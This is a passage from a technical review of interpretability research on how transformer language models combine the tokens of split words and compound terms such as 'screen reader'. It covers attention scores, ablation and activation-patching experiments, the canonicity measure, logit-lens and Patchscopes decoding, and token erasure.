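The analysis covers the first of 12 layers in a small model from 2019. After that layer, the vector at " screen" already contains information from other tokens, so a table of vocabulary pairs no longer accounts for the scores. In Kaplan and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B, the extra attention between pieces first appears in layer 1, not layer 0. The layer easiest to read from the weights may therefore not be the most important for detokenization.

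The six-term formula also doesn't apply directly to many newer models. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 have no biases in these calculations, so the last two terms are zero. With RoPE, the affinity between two tokens also changes with their distance. One could still fix the distance at one token and compute the first-layer score for " reader" and " screen".

Elhage and colleagues note that even within one head, query-key scores aren't comparable between different attending tokens, so a score of 20 may mean something different for " reader" than for "iens". Kamoda and colleagues avoid this by ranking the candidates separately for each attending token. Low scores can also mislead, since a head may give a pair a low score because another head already handles it.

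A high affinity is evidence that training has linked two tokens, but the link may reflect little more than how often they occur together. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) shows mathematically that, early in training, the attention matrices capture a correlation that depends on how well one token predicts what follows the other. Training can pick this up from counts of words and their contexts. If "hot" and "black" predicted what follows "dog" equally well, the two pairs could have the same affinity, although only "hot dog" names a food.

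The calculation would be easy to run for "screen reader" in GPT-2 small, provided both words are single tokens there. It would rank every vocabulary entry by its affinity with " reader" in head 7 and compare " screen" with " green", " mind" and " avid". "Mind reader" is another compound, while "avid reader" is a common phrase whose meaning follows from its words. If " screen" and " avid" ranked equally high, the head would be tracking familiar pairs, whether or not they form terms.

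## Experiments that change the pattern, the signal or the MLP

A head can have a high affinity for " screen" before " reader" without the model's answers depending on it. To test whether they do, researchers change one quantity inside the model, let the rest of the computation run as usual and compare the results. For the tokens of a term, the obvious choices are the attention pattern, the value vectors and the output of the MLP.

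These experiments mainly use ablation or activation patching. Ablation removes a component's output. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), a review of such experiments, distinguishes zero ablation, which sets the output to zero, from mean ablation, which replaces it with its average over a dataset. Mean ablation is less likely to put later layers into a state that never occurs with ordinary text. Activation patching copies an internal vector from one run of the model into another. Ablation can show that the model depends on a component for a given input, and patching can also show what the component contributes, because the model's output may shift towards its output in the run the vector came from.

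### The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

Some early experiments on attention patterns addressed the broader question of whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this mostly on recurrent classifiers, which process a text word by word and apply a single attention layer before giving an answer.

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a model's answer, changing the weights should change the answer, but often it didn't. One classifier put a heavy weight on "waste" in a film review and gave the review a score of 0.01, which is strongly negative. They found another set of weights that emphasized "was" and produced the same score. Shuffling the weights at random changed the score by a median of only 0.006.

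The weights also agreed poorly with importance scores from gradients. On a large set of film reviews, the average rank correlation was 0.37 for the recurrent network, compared with about 0.65 for a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer. This is probably because a recurrent network mixes the words before it computes attention. The vector at "was" then holds information about "waste", so it matters less which of the two gets the weight. Transformers mix tokens in the same way after the first layer.

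Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year. According to Kadem and Zheng, they distinguished plausible explanations, which fit what people expect, from faithful ones, which correctly predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model. A heavy line from " reader" to " screen" looks plausible, but only an experiment can show whether it is faithful. The 2019 experiments are not much help in judging this for a language model, because they changed the only attention layer of a small classifier. A language model has hundreds of heads, and later layers can compensate for a change in an earlier one.

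### Two experiments that change only the pattern

Two studies from 2026 changed attention patterns in transformers, with very different results. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) moved patterns between checkpoints of Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model read a string of numbers and then the same string without its last token, which it had to supply. Models learned this abruptly. In one 410M model, the probability of the right token stayed near zero for most of training and then jumped to about 0.6 between two neighbouring checkpoints.

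The researchers ran the same text through the checkpoint just before the jump and the one just after it. They then gave a head in the earlier model the later model's attention weights, but kept the earlier model's value vectors:

```
normal output of the head:     α_earlier · V_earlier
patched output:                α_later · V_earlier
```

They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right token. Patching as many as 16 of the best ones together restored most of the ability. Two of the heads had gone from nearly uniform attention to a clear pattern, one attending to the previous token and the other to the token that the model should copy. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), the team's web article, reports that these two alone recover most of the gain. The paper puts more emphasis on how the contribution is spread over many heads.

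Choosing heads by their effect on one prompt and then testing them on the same prompt makes a large effect easier to find. Still, the selected heads do seem related to the task, since the sets of 16 heads chosen for different prompts of the same kind overlapped nearly five times as much as expected by chance. The similarity between neighbouring checkpoints also makes a large effect easier to find. The earlier model evidently had value vectors and MLPs that could already perform the task, and lacked only the right attention patterns.

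Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, changed attention patterns in vision-language models, which process pieces of an image as tokens alongside the text. Some image tokens act as attention sinks, receiving at least 100 times an even share of the attention within the image although they lie outside the object the question is about. Zhang and colleagues found that the keys of these tokens point in nearly the same direction as the key of the text's sink. They removed the image sinks by shifting their keys along that direction to the median for the image, without changing the queries or values.

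Four of the models had such sinks and used full attention, in which every token can attend to all earlier ones. Before the change, their most-attended image token was almost never on the relevant object. Afterwards, it was on the object in 16 to 72 percent of cases, depending on the model, but accuracy moved by at most three points and 94 to 99 percent of the answers stayed the same. Most of the freed attention went to the text sink. When the researchers forced it onto the image instead, attention to the relevant object rose by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy still didn't change.

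The two results fit together once the value vectors come into the calculation. If only the weights change, a head's output changes by

```
change in output(i) = sum over all j ≤ i of [α_new(i, j) − α_old(i, j)] vⱼ
```

In the invented row from the value-weighting example, the start token's value vector has a length of 0.1 and that of " screen" has a length of 4. Moving 0.30 of the weight from the start token to another sink whose value vector has a length of 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.06, while moving it to " screen" changes the output by about 1.2. The image sinks in the four models passed on almost nothing, so taking attention away from them did little harm. Gemma 4 models were an exception. Most of their layers attend only within a limited window that often doesn't reach the text sink. The image sinks there have value vectors of ordinary size, and the model uses what they contain.

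Finding the right token was also harder in the copying task than in "screen reader", because the model had to pick one token among many and the right one depended on the text. The token " screen" is always directly before " reader", and previous-token heads learn to attend there early in training. For a compound term, the attention pattern therefore probably matters less than what the heads read from that position and what the MLP does with it.

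### Canonicity

To test those two steps, researchers need to know when a model has joined the tokens correctly. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter use words that have their own vocabulary entry but can also be spelled out from smaller tokens. Llama-2-7B normally receives "table" as one token. The researchers can instead feed it "ta" + "ble" and check whether the model ends up in the same state as it does with the single token.

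They call their measure canonicity. It is the cosine similarity between two vectors from the residual stream, one at the last piece of the split word and the other at the single token:

```
canonicity = cos(h_split, h_single)

h_split:    residual stream after layer 30, at the last piece of the split word
h_single:   residual stream after layer 30, at the word's single token
```

Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, numbered from 0, so layer 30 is the second to last. The last layer reshapes the vector to predict the next token, which makes it less suitable for the comparison.

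Canonicity would mean little if it had no connection with the model's predictions. Busigin and Pinter sorted the splits into five equal groups by canonicity. In the top group, the most likely next token after the split word was the same as after the single token 78 percent of the time. In the bottom group it was 24 percent. Here are examples from the words with the largest difference between their best and worst split:

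| Word | Split | Canonicity | Most likely next tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| shown | "sh" + "own" | 0.96 | "in", "on", "below" |
| shown | "show" + "n" | 0.29 | "ights", "roll", "eth" |
| median | "med" + "ian" | 0.92 | "et", "income", "of" |
| median | "media" + "n" | 0.26 | "ation", "in", "ama" |
| cried | "c" + "ried" | 0.92 | "out", a comma, "the" |
| cried | "cr" + "ied" | 0.29 | "ie", "it", "e" |

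After "show" + "n", the model predicts "ights", so it seems to have read the "n" as the start of a new word, "nights". This split follows the grammar of the word but fails, while the arbitrary split "sh" + "own" works well. A split that looks sensible to a person evidently doesn't guarantee that the model can put the word back together.

Canonicity only compares one state of a model with another state of the same model, so a split word could score low and yet be represented in some other form that later layers can use. The drop in agreement from 78 to 24 percent suggests that this isn't usually the case, but the measure can't rule it out for a particular word.

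### Activation patching with matched pairs

Busigin and Pinter then built pairs of split words that share one piece. In each pair, one split succeeds and the other fails, and their canonicity differs by at least 0.30.

- In 6,409 pairs, the last piece is the same. For example, "po" + "or" gives "poor" with a canonicity of 0.91, while "err" + "or" gives "error" with only 0.48.
- In 6,254 pairs, the first piece is the same. For example, "fo" + "lder" has a canonicity of 0.94 and "fo" + "od" has 0.51.

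The pairs separate the effects of attention from those of the MLPs. In "po" + "or" and "err" + "or", the last position starts with the same vector, so any later difference there must come from what attention brings from the first piece. In "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", attention reads from the same first piece, so the difference must come mainly from the last piece and how the model processes it.

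For the first kind of pair, the patching experiment works like this:

1. Run "po" + "or" and save the output of layer 1's attention heads at "or".
2. Run "err" + "or", but overwrite the same output with the saved vector.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual.
4. Compare the layer-30 vector at "or" with the one for the single token "poor".

The score is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

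```
gap closed = (patched − unpatched) / (successful − unpatched)
```

All three terms are similarities to the word in the successful run, here "poor". On average, the similarity was 0.44 without the patch, 0.69 with it and 0.91 in the successful run. The patch therefore closed 53 percent of the gap (0.25 of 0.47). A vector from an unrelated word closed only 8 percent.

The two kinds of pair gave nearly opposite results:

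| Output patched at the last piece | Pairs with the same last piece | Pairs with the same first piece |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, layer 1 | 53% | 1% |
| MLP, layer 1 | under 28% | 53% |

When the first pieces differ, the attention output matters most. The best single MLP, in layer 2, closed 28 percent of the gap. Swapping layer 1's attention output has hardly any effect when the first pieces match, because the output is almost the same in both runs, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95.

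The patches also changed the model's predictions. With the attention patch, the most likely next token matched the one after the successful word, such as "poor", in 27.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.5 percent without the patch and 60.4 percent in the successful run. This result matters because a patch could in principle move a vector closer to a target without affecting anything the model does.

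Busigin and Pinter conclude that the model joins split words in two stages. Attention brings a signal from the first piece, and the MLP combines it with the last piece. The evidence for the second stage is weaker. In the pairs with the same first piece, the MLP output from "fo" + "lder" must also hold information about "lder" alone, because the MLP reads the vector at that position. Some of the 53 percent may therefore come from "lder" rather than "folder". The published control doesn't rule this out, because its unrelated words, which closed 12 percent, don't share the last piece. Patching in the MLP output at "lder" after a different first piece could test it.

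### What the heads read from the first piece

A few heads account for most of the attention effect. Patching head 27 of layer 1 closes 17 percent of the gap, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closes 7 percent. Patching all three at once closes 39 percent, well above the 24 percent expected from adding the separate effects, so they must act jointly. The rest of the 53 percent comes from small contributions by the layer's other heads.

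Busigin and Pinter next patched the parts of each head separately. Nearly all of the effect came from the value vectors at the first piece. Patching the queries, the keys or the attention patterns made almost no difference. An attention plot therefore shows little about why "po" + "or" succeeds where "err" + "or" fails. The heads' attention weights are much the same in both cases, or differ in ways that don't matter, but the heads read different vectors.

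Attention patterns still matter, because head 27 could not pass on the value vector from the first piece without attending to it. Patching can reveal only the effects of things that differ between the two runs, and here the attended position was the same in both. The inputs were also just a start token and the two pieces, so the patterns had little room to differ. In a long sentence, a head has many more chances to attend to the wrong token.

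The signal is small. On average, the output of the three heads has a cosine similarity of 0.053 with the input vector of the whole word, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. Two random directions in the model's 4,096 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about ±0.016. The similarity for the three heads has a rank correlation of 0.52 with whether the model joins the pieces successfully. Attention thus seems to push the vector at "or" slightly towards "poor", while the MLPs seem to do most of the joining.

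The signal mainly identifies the first piece. Head 27 writes almost the same vector (similarity 0.998) in pairs such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", although one split succeeds and the other fails. The vector therefore can't encode that the two pieces form a word. As with the first-layer heads in GPT-2, a later part of the model has to respond to the combination.

Layer 1 also moves information between ordinary words, so the researchers ran a control with 1,000 sequences of two single-token words. Paired sequences, such as "the cat" and "a cat", had the same last word but different first words. These sequences have no single-token version for reference, so the score was the similarity to the layer-30 vector of the run that supplied the patch, which for split words is the successful run. On this measure, the attention patch closed 6.2 percent of the gap for ordinary words and 50.8 percent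 for split words.

An eightfold difference is strong evidence that the model treats split words differently from adjacent words in general, but it doesn't show how the model treats open compounds. "The" and "a" have similar meanings and barely change what "cat" refers to, whereas "screen" completely changes the meaning of "reader". The score for "screen reader" could be close to either figure or between them.

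### Composition or retrieval in the MLP

Kaplan and colleagues argue that the MLPs retrieve the word from an inner lexicon, a store of words in the model's weights that is larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. Busigin and Pinter disagree, arguing that the layer 1 MLP builds the representation through a continuous transformation.

The main evidence for retrieval comes from ablations in Llama-2-7B. Kaplan and colleagues split single-token words before a common suffix, as in "eat" + "ing". They then zeroed the MLP outputs at the suffix that could be decoded as the whole word. These outputs came from only about 5 percent of layers, or one or two per word. The share of words that could be recovered from the residual stream fell from 85 to 18 percent. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen MLP outputs had little or no effect.

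That drop is partly built into the test. The researchers chose the outputs because they pointed towards the whole word, so removing them was bound to leave the residual stream pointing less in that direction. A second experiment avoids this problem by testing the model's answers. It asked for the capitals of countries whose names the researchers had split in two:

| Condition | Correct capitals |
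|---|---|
| Name as a single token | 95% |
| Name split in two | 88% |
| Split, random MLP outputs removed | 74% |
| Split, outputs carrying the country's name removed | 41% |

Removing the selected outputs lowered the score by 33 points more than removing random ones, so these outputs help the model use information about the country. That is much closer to meaning than recovering a spelling is. However, the control matched only the number of outputs. If the selected ones were also larger, or more often in layers that matter for recalling facts, part of the 33-point difference would be unrelated to the name.

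Busigin and Pinter multiplied the output of the layer 1 MLP at the last piece by a factor between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose from 0.78 at a factor of 0 to 0.95 at the normal factor of 1, then declined, with no threshold or sudden step. They take this to rule out the retrieval of discrete entries.

The experiment does not seem able to rule out that the MLP looks up a stored vector for "poor", because it scales the output after the MLP has computed it. Adding half of a stored vector would also bring the residual stream part of the way to "poor", so canonicity would still rise smoothly. A better test would change the MLP's input in small steps, from the signal that "err" sends to the one that "po" sends, and look for a sudden change in the output. Even a gradual change could come from several stored vectors that become active to different degrees.

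The two accounts are also closer than they sound. Kaplan and colleagues describe the lexicon as "soft", meaning that the model can store a word as a combination of several vectors and in more than one layer. This could explain another apparent conflict. Busigin and Pinter found that removing any single MLP output after layer 3 hardly affects canonicity, while Kaplan and colleagues think that retrieval only begins around layers 3 and 4. If several layers store the same word, the others would still supply it after one layer's MLP output is removed.

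Whichever account is right, the model has to store something about the pair "screen reader", because no general rule for combining the two words could produce the fact that the term refers to software for blind users. But that fact might be stored in later layers, in which case the early MLPs would only need to keep "screen" and "reader" together in a form that later layers can recognize.

### Relays in longer words

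With three or more pieces, the signal from the first can reach the last directly or through the pieces between them. Busigin and Pinter tested words of up to six pieces that differed only in the first, such as "ant" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion" and "part" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion". They patched the whole residual stream at the last piece, one layer at a time, and noted the first layer at which this closed 80 percent of the gap. By that layer, most of the signal has reached the last piece.

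Two-piece words reached 80 percent in layer 2, three-piece words in layer 5 and six-piece words in layer 6. The third piece adds about three layers, while each later piece adds less than one. Distance also matters, since the model needed only three layers when the middle piece of a three-piece word was the only one that differed.

To test whether the middle pieces pass the signal on, the researchers took a successful run and replaced the vectors at those positions with vectors from the failed run. The middle tokens are the same in both words, so their vectors can differ only in what they received from the first piece. Replacing them in layer 2 lowered canonicity at the last piece by 9 percent for three-piece words and 21 percent for five-piece words.

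In five-piece words, each middle position matters for only two or three layers, and these layers shift by about one with each position. This fits the idea that information moves along the word in steps, as with a chain of previous-token heads. The middle positions can also partly replace one another, since disturbing them all at once did 1.6 times as much damage as the total from disturbing them one by one.

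### Twelve models and three position encodings

Busigin and Pinter repeated the tests on twelve models from eight families and found both stages in every one. The number of layers varied widely, and the only design feature they examined that matched the difference was the position encoding. They put the range at 1 to 5 layers for models with RoPE and 5 to 10 for those with learned absolute positions. The results for each model give the first layer that reaches 80 percent when the first piece differs:

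| Position encoding | Models | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 6 | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | 1 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | 5 | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

They suggest that a head with RoPE or ALiBi can single out the previous piece in one step, while learned positions may spread the transfer over several layers. They haven't tested this. A test would require two models that differ only in their position encoding, and no two of the twelve do. The closest pair is GPT-J and GPT-Neo, which share a tokenizer and training data. GPT-J reaches 80 percent in layer 1 and GPT-Neo in layer 5, but GPT-J also has more than four times as many parameters.

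The first layer, which Kamoda and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small, may start the process, but these results show that it is far from completing it. In the two larger GPT-2 models among the twelve, patching the residual stream after layer 1 closes 2.3 percent of the gap, and the figure doesn't reach 80 percent until layer 7.

Three of the RoPE models are from the Pythia family, which Salas and Tran used to study "screen reader". All three reach 80 percent in layer 3 for two-piece words, so attention in later layers to the first piece is mostly unnecessary for joining a split word. The late binding that Salas reports for models that can define accessibility terms would have to serve some other purpose, unless open compounds take much longer to join than split words.

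Most of the patching used words without any surrounding text. To test whether the results might carry over to sentences, the researchers fitted a probe to the layer 2 vectors of Llama-2-7B, looking for a single direction that separates splits with high and low canonicity. The probe scored an AUROC of 0.94 on isolated words. A probe fitted only to isolated words scored 0.91 on different words in sentences from Wikipedia. The early signs of success thus look much the same with and without context, which is encouraging, but the probe doesn't test whether patching has the same effect in ordinary sentences.

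### What an ablation can establish

Ablations are easier to run than matched patching experiments, and researchers often use them to assign roles to heads. Removing a head can make a model worse at defining "screen reader" even if the head only keeps the residual stream in its normal range or helps the model follow the question, so this result alone doesn't show that it is a "screen reader" head.

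A small effect is equally ambiguous, because if two heads do the same job, removing either may change little while removing both changes a lot. Kadem and Zheng point out that this undermines the usual reading of ablations, which assumes that a component's importance doesn't depend on other components. In Llama-2-7B, heads 24, 27 and 28 interact, so the importance of each depends on the others. Both problems could affect Tran's ablations.

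Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested how far the usual evidence supports claims about a head's role. The study used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and five kinds of simple task, such as arithmetic and questions about dates. It put four questions to the heads:

- Does removing the head damage this task more than others?
- Can a probe read information about the task from the head's output?
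- Does restoring the head's original output in the same prompt repair the damage?
- Does moving the output into a different prompt change which computation the model performs?

Quirke removed five heads from a Qwen model that was adding and subtracting clock times. The log-probability of the correct answer fell by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 for other tasks. Restoring the leading head's output in the prompt reversed 82 percent of the damage from removing that head. A probe could also decode information about the task from the selected heads. Many studies would conclude from these results that the head signals whether to add or subtract.

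Quirke then copied the head's output from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. If the head carried the instruction to add, this should have made the sum more likely. The sum's log-probability did rise, by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in a control that used the output from another prompt asking for the same computation as the subtraction prompt. The patch had moved something general about the context. Without the control, the first result would have looked like a successful transfer of "addition".

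None of the heads given the full test passed it cleanly. The test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and Quirke doesn't claim that transferable states are absent elsewhere. The method could detect such a state in some conditions. In Qwen, adding a known task vector to a prompt that left the task open raised the success rate from 27 to 80 percent. But the same vector had no effect on a prompt that explicitly asked for a different task, so the negative results might partly reflect a weakness of the method.

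These tasks are quite different from joining the tokens of a term, but the four questions apply there too. Busigin and Pinter have evidence of the fourth kind for split words. They moved a signal from "po" + "or" into "err" + "or", and the model behaved more as if its input were "poor", while signals from unrelated words had little effect. The signal was about the first piece, so the result supports the claim that these heads carry the identity of "po", but it doesn't support calling them "poor" heads.

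### Terms with no single-token form

The paired design compares a split word with a single token, so it leaves out every word that the tokenizer always splits, including most rare words, technical terms and names. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that joining the pieces probably matters most for these words, and that their method can't show whether the same two stages apply to them.

Such words could differ in either direction. Llama-2-7B's tokenizer has a token for "poor", so the model rarely if ever received the word as "po" + "or" in training and had little opportunity to learn to combine them. A word such as "interpretability" is always split, so the model has had much more training on its pieces together. But the model has never had a single vector for the whole word as a target, and it may represent the word in a way that canonicity would not capture.

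"Screen reader" is even further from the tested cases, because both of its tokens are complete words. The measure from the two-word control would still work, because it compares the patched run with another run and needs no single token. One could save the attention output at " reader" in "screen reader" and patch it into "avid reader", layer by layer. In a RoPE model, the compound would resemble a split word if patching layer 1 closed about half of the gap, and "the cat" if it closed about 6 percent.

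The experiment would need many compounds. It would also need ordinary pairs such as "green reader" for comparison, because a first word with an unusual meaning might have a large effect in any pair. It could include "screen reader" and "screen door", which share their first word, to test the MLP's role. Even a large effect would show only that the vector at " reader" had moved towards its state in the other run. To learn whether that state includes anything about software, researchers would have to decode the vector or ask the model a question whose answer depends on it.

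## What can be decoded from the last token of a term

Once attention has carried "screen" to " reader", the vector at " reader" might hold the two words in separate directions, or it might hold one representation of the whole term. "Screen reader" has no single-token form to compare that vector with, unlike the split words in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, so researchers have to decode the vector instead, mostly in one of three ways.

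### Probes, the logit lens and Patchscopes

Here h is the vector at the last token of a term, taken from the residual stream after some layer.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | h, from many labelled examples | A label from a fixed set, such as "word" or "nonword" |
| Logit lens | h, multiplied by one of the model's own vocabulary matrices | A score for every token in the vocabulary |
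| Patchscopes | h, placed at one position of a different prompt | Text that the model generates |

Researchers train a probe on vectors whose labels they know and test it on others. A high score means that the vectors differ in a way that matches the labels, but later layers may ignore that difference. The probe may also do some of the work of combining the words' features itself. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that represents "red" and "triangle" as separate directions. A probe that reads the sum of the two would seem to have found a "red triangle" feature. Similarly, a probe could detect "screen reader" in a vector that only represents the two words separately.

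The logit lens needs no training. After its last layer, a model multiplies the vector at each position by an output matrix, W_U, to score every vocabulary entry as the next token. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a vector from an earlier layer:

```
normal prediction:    softmax(W_U h)    with h from the last layer
logit lens:           softmax(W_U h)    with h from an earlier layer
```

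Multiplying the vector by W_U shows which next token it already makes most likely. Kaplan and colleagues wanted to decode the current word, so they replaced W_U with the matrix of input vectors. In both versions each answer is a single vocabulary entry, so the method can return " screen" or " reader" but not "screen reader".

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) gets around this limit by having the model generate text. It runs a second prompt, such as "Tell me facts about X", replaces the vector at X with h and lets the model continue. The second prompt contains nothing else from the original text, so anything specific to that text must have come through h. But as Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out, the layers after the patch can add information, so the answer may include information that h doesn't contain.

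Their example, "Alexander the Great", shows both sides of this. Like "screen reader", the name consists of ordinary words. They decoded its last token at successive layers. The early vectors produced text about Great Britain, later ones produced text about the Great Depression, and still later ones produced text about Alexander the Great. The original text mentioned neither Britain nor a depression, so the model must have filled these in from a vector that held little more than "Great". But "Great" alone would hardly lead to Alexander, so by the time the answers referred to him, the last token must have held something that identified the whole name.

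### Real words and shuffled pieces

Kaplan and colleagues first tested whether the vectors in Llama-2-7B differ between real words and nonwords. They took 10,000 words of two to four tokens from a collection of books. To make the nonwords, they shuffled the tokens but kept each in a position where it normally occurs, so that "ing" still came at the end. Their probe labeled each test item by majority vote among the four training items with the most similar vectors. Guessing would score 50 percent.

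At the last token, the probe did little better than guessing in the first layers. Its accuracy rose between layers 2 and 6, peaked at 89 percent in layer 13 and fell slightly after layer 20. Llama 3 8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B showed the same pattern.

The model might only register that certain pieces often occur together. To check this, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test at the second-to-last token of words with at least three pieces, and accuracy reached only 61 percent. They conclude that the signal depends on the word being complete. The gap supports that conclusion, but more evidence is also available at the last token. In a three-piece item, the last token comes after two joins between pieces and the middle token after only one. A model that only tracked how familiar each join was would therefore also give higher accuracy at the last token.

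The probe's errors don't show which of these explanations is right. It classified "Unitarianism" as a nonword and "nonwith" as a word. The model may lack an entry for "Unitarianism", or the word's pieces may just form an unfamiliar sequence. Even a perfect score would show only that the model separates words from nonwords, not that the vector identifies which word it represents.

### Regenerating a word from one vector

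To test whether the vector identifies the word, Kaplan and colleagues used the logit lens and Patchscopes. They split words that have their own vocabulary entry, either by cutting them into random pieces or by adding a typo. "Development" without its "p", for example, becomes "de" + "vel" + "oment". They counted the logit lens as successful if the closest input vector was that of the original word.

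That doesn't work for words that the tokenizer always splits, because they have no input vector. For these, the researchers used the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)" and replaced X with the vector from the word's last token. The model succeeded if it wrote out all the pieces of the word. In both experiments, 100 tokens of the original text came before the word. These are the results for Llama-2-7B:

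| Words | Method | Best layers | Recovered there | Recovered in at least one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-token words, cut into pieces | Logit lens | about 15 | over 80% | 93.2% |
| One-token words with a typo | Logit lens | about 15 | about 40% | 66% |
| Words that are always split | Patchscopes | 5–7 | 64% | 77.4% |

In the typo result, the pieces don't spell the word. The model can only get from "oment" to "development" by using the earlier pieces, the surrounding text or both. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) used a more extreme split, with the text broken into single characters, and decoded a substantial share of the words from the hidden states of every model. Its test is more lenient, since the right word only has to be among the five best matches.

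Patchscopes works best about eight layers earlier than the logit lens. This is probably partly because the logit lens needs the vector to already resemble the word's input vector, while with Patchscopes the layers after the patch can do the remaining processing. Decoding gets worse in later layers, possibly because the model replaces information about the current word with its prediction of the next.

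For 22.6 percent of the always-split words, the model failed to repeat the word correctly from any layer. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model's inner lexicon may lack these words. It is also possible that a vector represents the word in a form that doesn't work when it enters at the bottom of the network, or that the model encodes the word's rough meaning but misspells it. Testing ordinary one-token words with the same prompt would show how often the method itself fails.

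The successes could also have more than one explanation. To write "un" + "h" + "appiness" from one vector, the model only needs that vector to distinguish "unhappiness" from other words. The vector can do this without representing sadness, just as a catalogue number can identify a book without describing it. It might even contain the three pieces separately, which the model could then write out in order.

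Another experiment comes closer to testing whether the vector can do the work of the word. Kaplan and colleagues added always-split words to the vocabulary of Llama-2-7B, using their decoded vectors as the new entries. They compared this with entries made by averaging the vectors of each word's pieces:

| Text | Original model | Decoded vectors | Averaged pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 52.2% | 51.9% | 47.3% |
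| Arabic Wikipedia | 53.5% | 53.2% | 21.1% |

The figures are the share of all tokens that the model predicted correctly. The model did almost as well with the decoded vectors as before, so a single vector can evidently replace the pieces in ordinary text. An average, which loses the order of the pieces and anything the model has learned about their combination, did much worse, especially in Arabic. However, the decoded vectors went through a learned conversion and a short round of training before use, and the method skips words that Patchscopes can't recover. Next-token prediction also depends heavily on grammar, so a vector can be good enough for it without representing the word's full meaning.

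### Token erasure

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found that the pieces of a term become much harder to read from its last token within a few layers. A probe should be able to read them there if the last token held them side by side. The researchers trained linear probes on Llama-2-7B and Llama 3 8B to name the token at a given position, or one of its neighbours, from the vector at that position. At " Wars" in "Star Wars", for example, one probe should return " Wars" and another " Star".

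The probes were tested on names from factual sentences that the model could complete correctly. At most tokens, the probes could still identify the current and previous tokens after the early layers. Their accuracy on both fell sharply at the last token of a name, and much less at first and middle tokens. For single-token names, the probes identified the previous token with nearly 100 percent accuracy, so the drop doesn't come from being a name or the end of one. The last tokens of names in Wikipedia and of words split into several tokens showed the same drop.

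Feucht and colleagues call this erasure and interpret it as a trace of the model replacing the separate tokens with a representation of the whole. It probably isn't caused by the probes having too few training examples from names. The researchers found that sequences from names were about as common in the training data as other sequences, and removing the few frequent exceptions didn't change the result.

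"Erasure" may overstate what the probes show, because a linear probe can also fail when the information is still there but in a form the probe wasn't trained to read. In the same model, Patchscopes can regenerate the spelling of most split words from vectors in layers 5 to 7, which are also the layers where the probes become worse at identifying the pieces. Both results would make sense if the vector comes to identify the whole word and the weights store its spelling, because the pieces would then no longer need their own directions in the vector.

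The researchers also turned the effect into a score for any sequence of tokens, using the fall in the probes' confidence between layers 1 and 9:

```
drop(t, i)    = probability of the token at t+i, read from position t in layer 1
                − the same probability in layer 9

score(p … q)  = [drop(q, 0) + sum over t from p to q, and i = −2 and −1,
                 of ±drop(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)
```

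The sequence runs from position p to position q and has n tokens. The sign is plus if the token at t+i is inside the sequence and minus if that token comes before the sequence. For "screen reader" in "the new screen reader", the score rises if the probes can no longer decode " screen" and " reader" at the position of " reader". It falls if they also can no longer decode " new", because the unit would then seem to start earlier.

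This method would be a convenient test for open compounds, but it is unreliable. In 500 Wikipedia articles, it picked out about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7B, of which 44.9 percent were split words or names. It found less than 2 percent of the split words and names in the articles. For Llama 3 8B, only 5 percent of the sequences it picked out were split words or names, although Feucht and colleagues note that many of the others were longer expressions, such as "gold medalists".

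Some of the high scores for Llama-2-7B went to open compounds and names, and others to sequences that are neither:

| Plausible unit | Score | Doubtful unit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lower case" | 0.74 | "0 Women" | 0.64 |
| "North Dakota" | 0.60 | "enn State" | 0.61 |
| "processing elements" | 0.60 | "began operations" | 0.58 |
| "Czech Republic" | 0.55 | "the Park" | 0.55 |

There is no list of the units a model uses, so nobody can say which of the doubtful ones are mistakes. The average drop at the ends of names is good evidence that the model treats those tokens differently from others. A high score for "screen reader" alone would be weak evidence, because "the Park" also gets a high score.

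### Neurons that respond to open compounds

Gurnee and colleagues studied 21 common open compounds whose words mean something different together than apart, including "social security", "credit card", "living room" and "side effects". For each compound, they collected up to 2,000 short texts that ended with it. For comparison, they added up to 4,000 texts that ended with the first word followed by something else, and up to 4,000 that ended with the second word preceded by something else. To detect "social security", a neuron therefore had to respond to "security" after "social", but not after other words.

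Gurnee and colleagues made this comparison, which Tran's and Salas's published figures lack, on models from the same Pythia family. Their probes could use only a limited number of MLP neurons at the last token, in the strictest case just one. For every compound, they found many individual neurons that distinguished it almost perfectly from the other pairs.

A neuron can do this with simple arithmetic once attention has brought in the first word. In this idealized version, x is 1 if the previous token is "social", and y is 1 if the current token is "security":

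```
neuron = max(0, x + y − 1)

"social security":       max(0, 1 + 1 − 1) = 1
"social" + other word:   max(0, 1 + 0 − 1) = 0
other word + "security": max(0, 0 + 1 − 1) = 0
```

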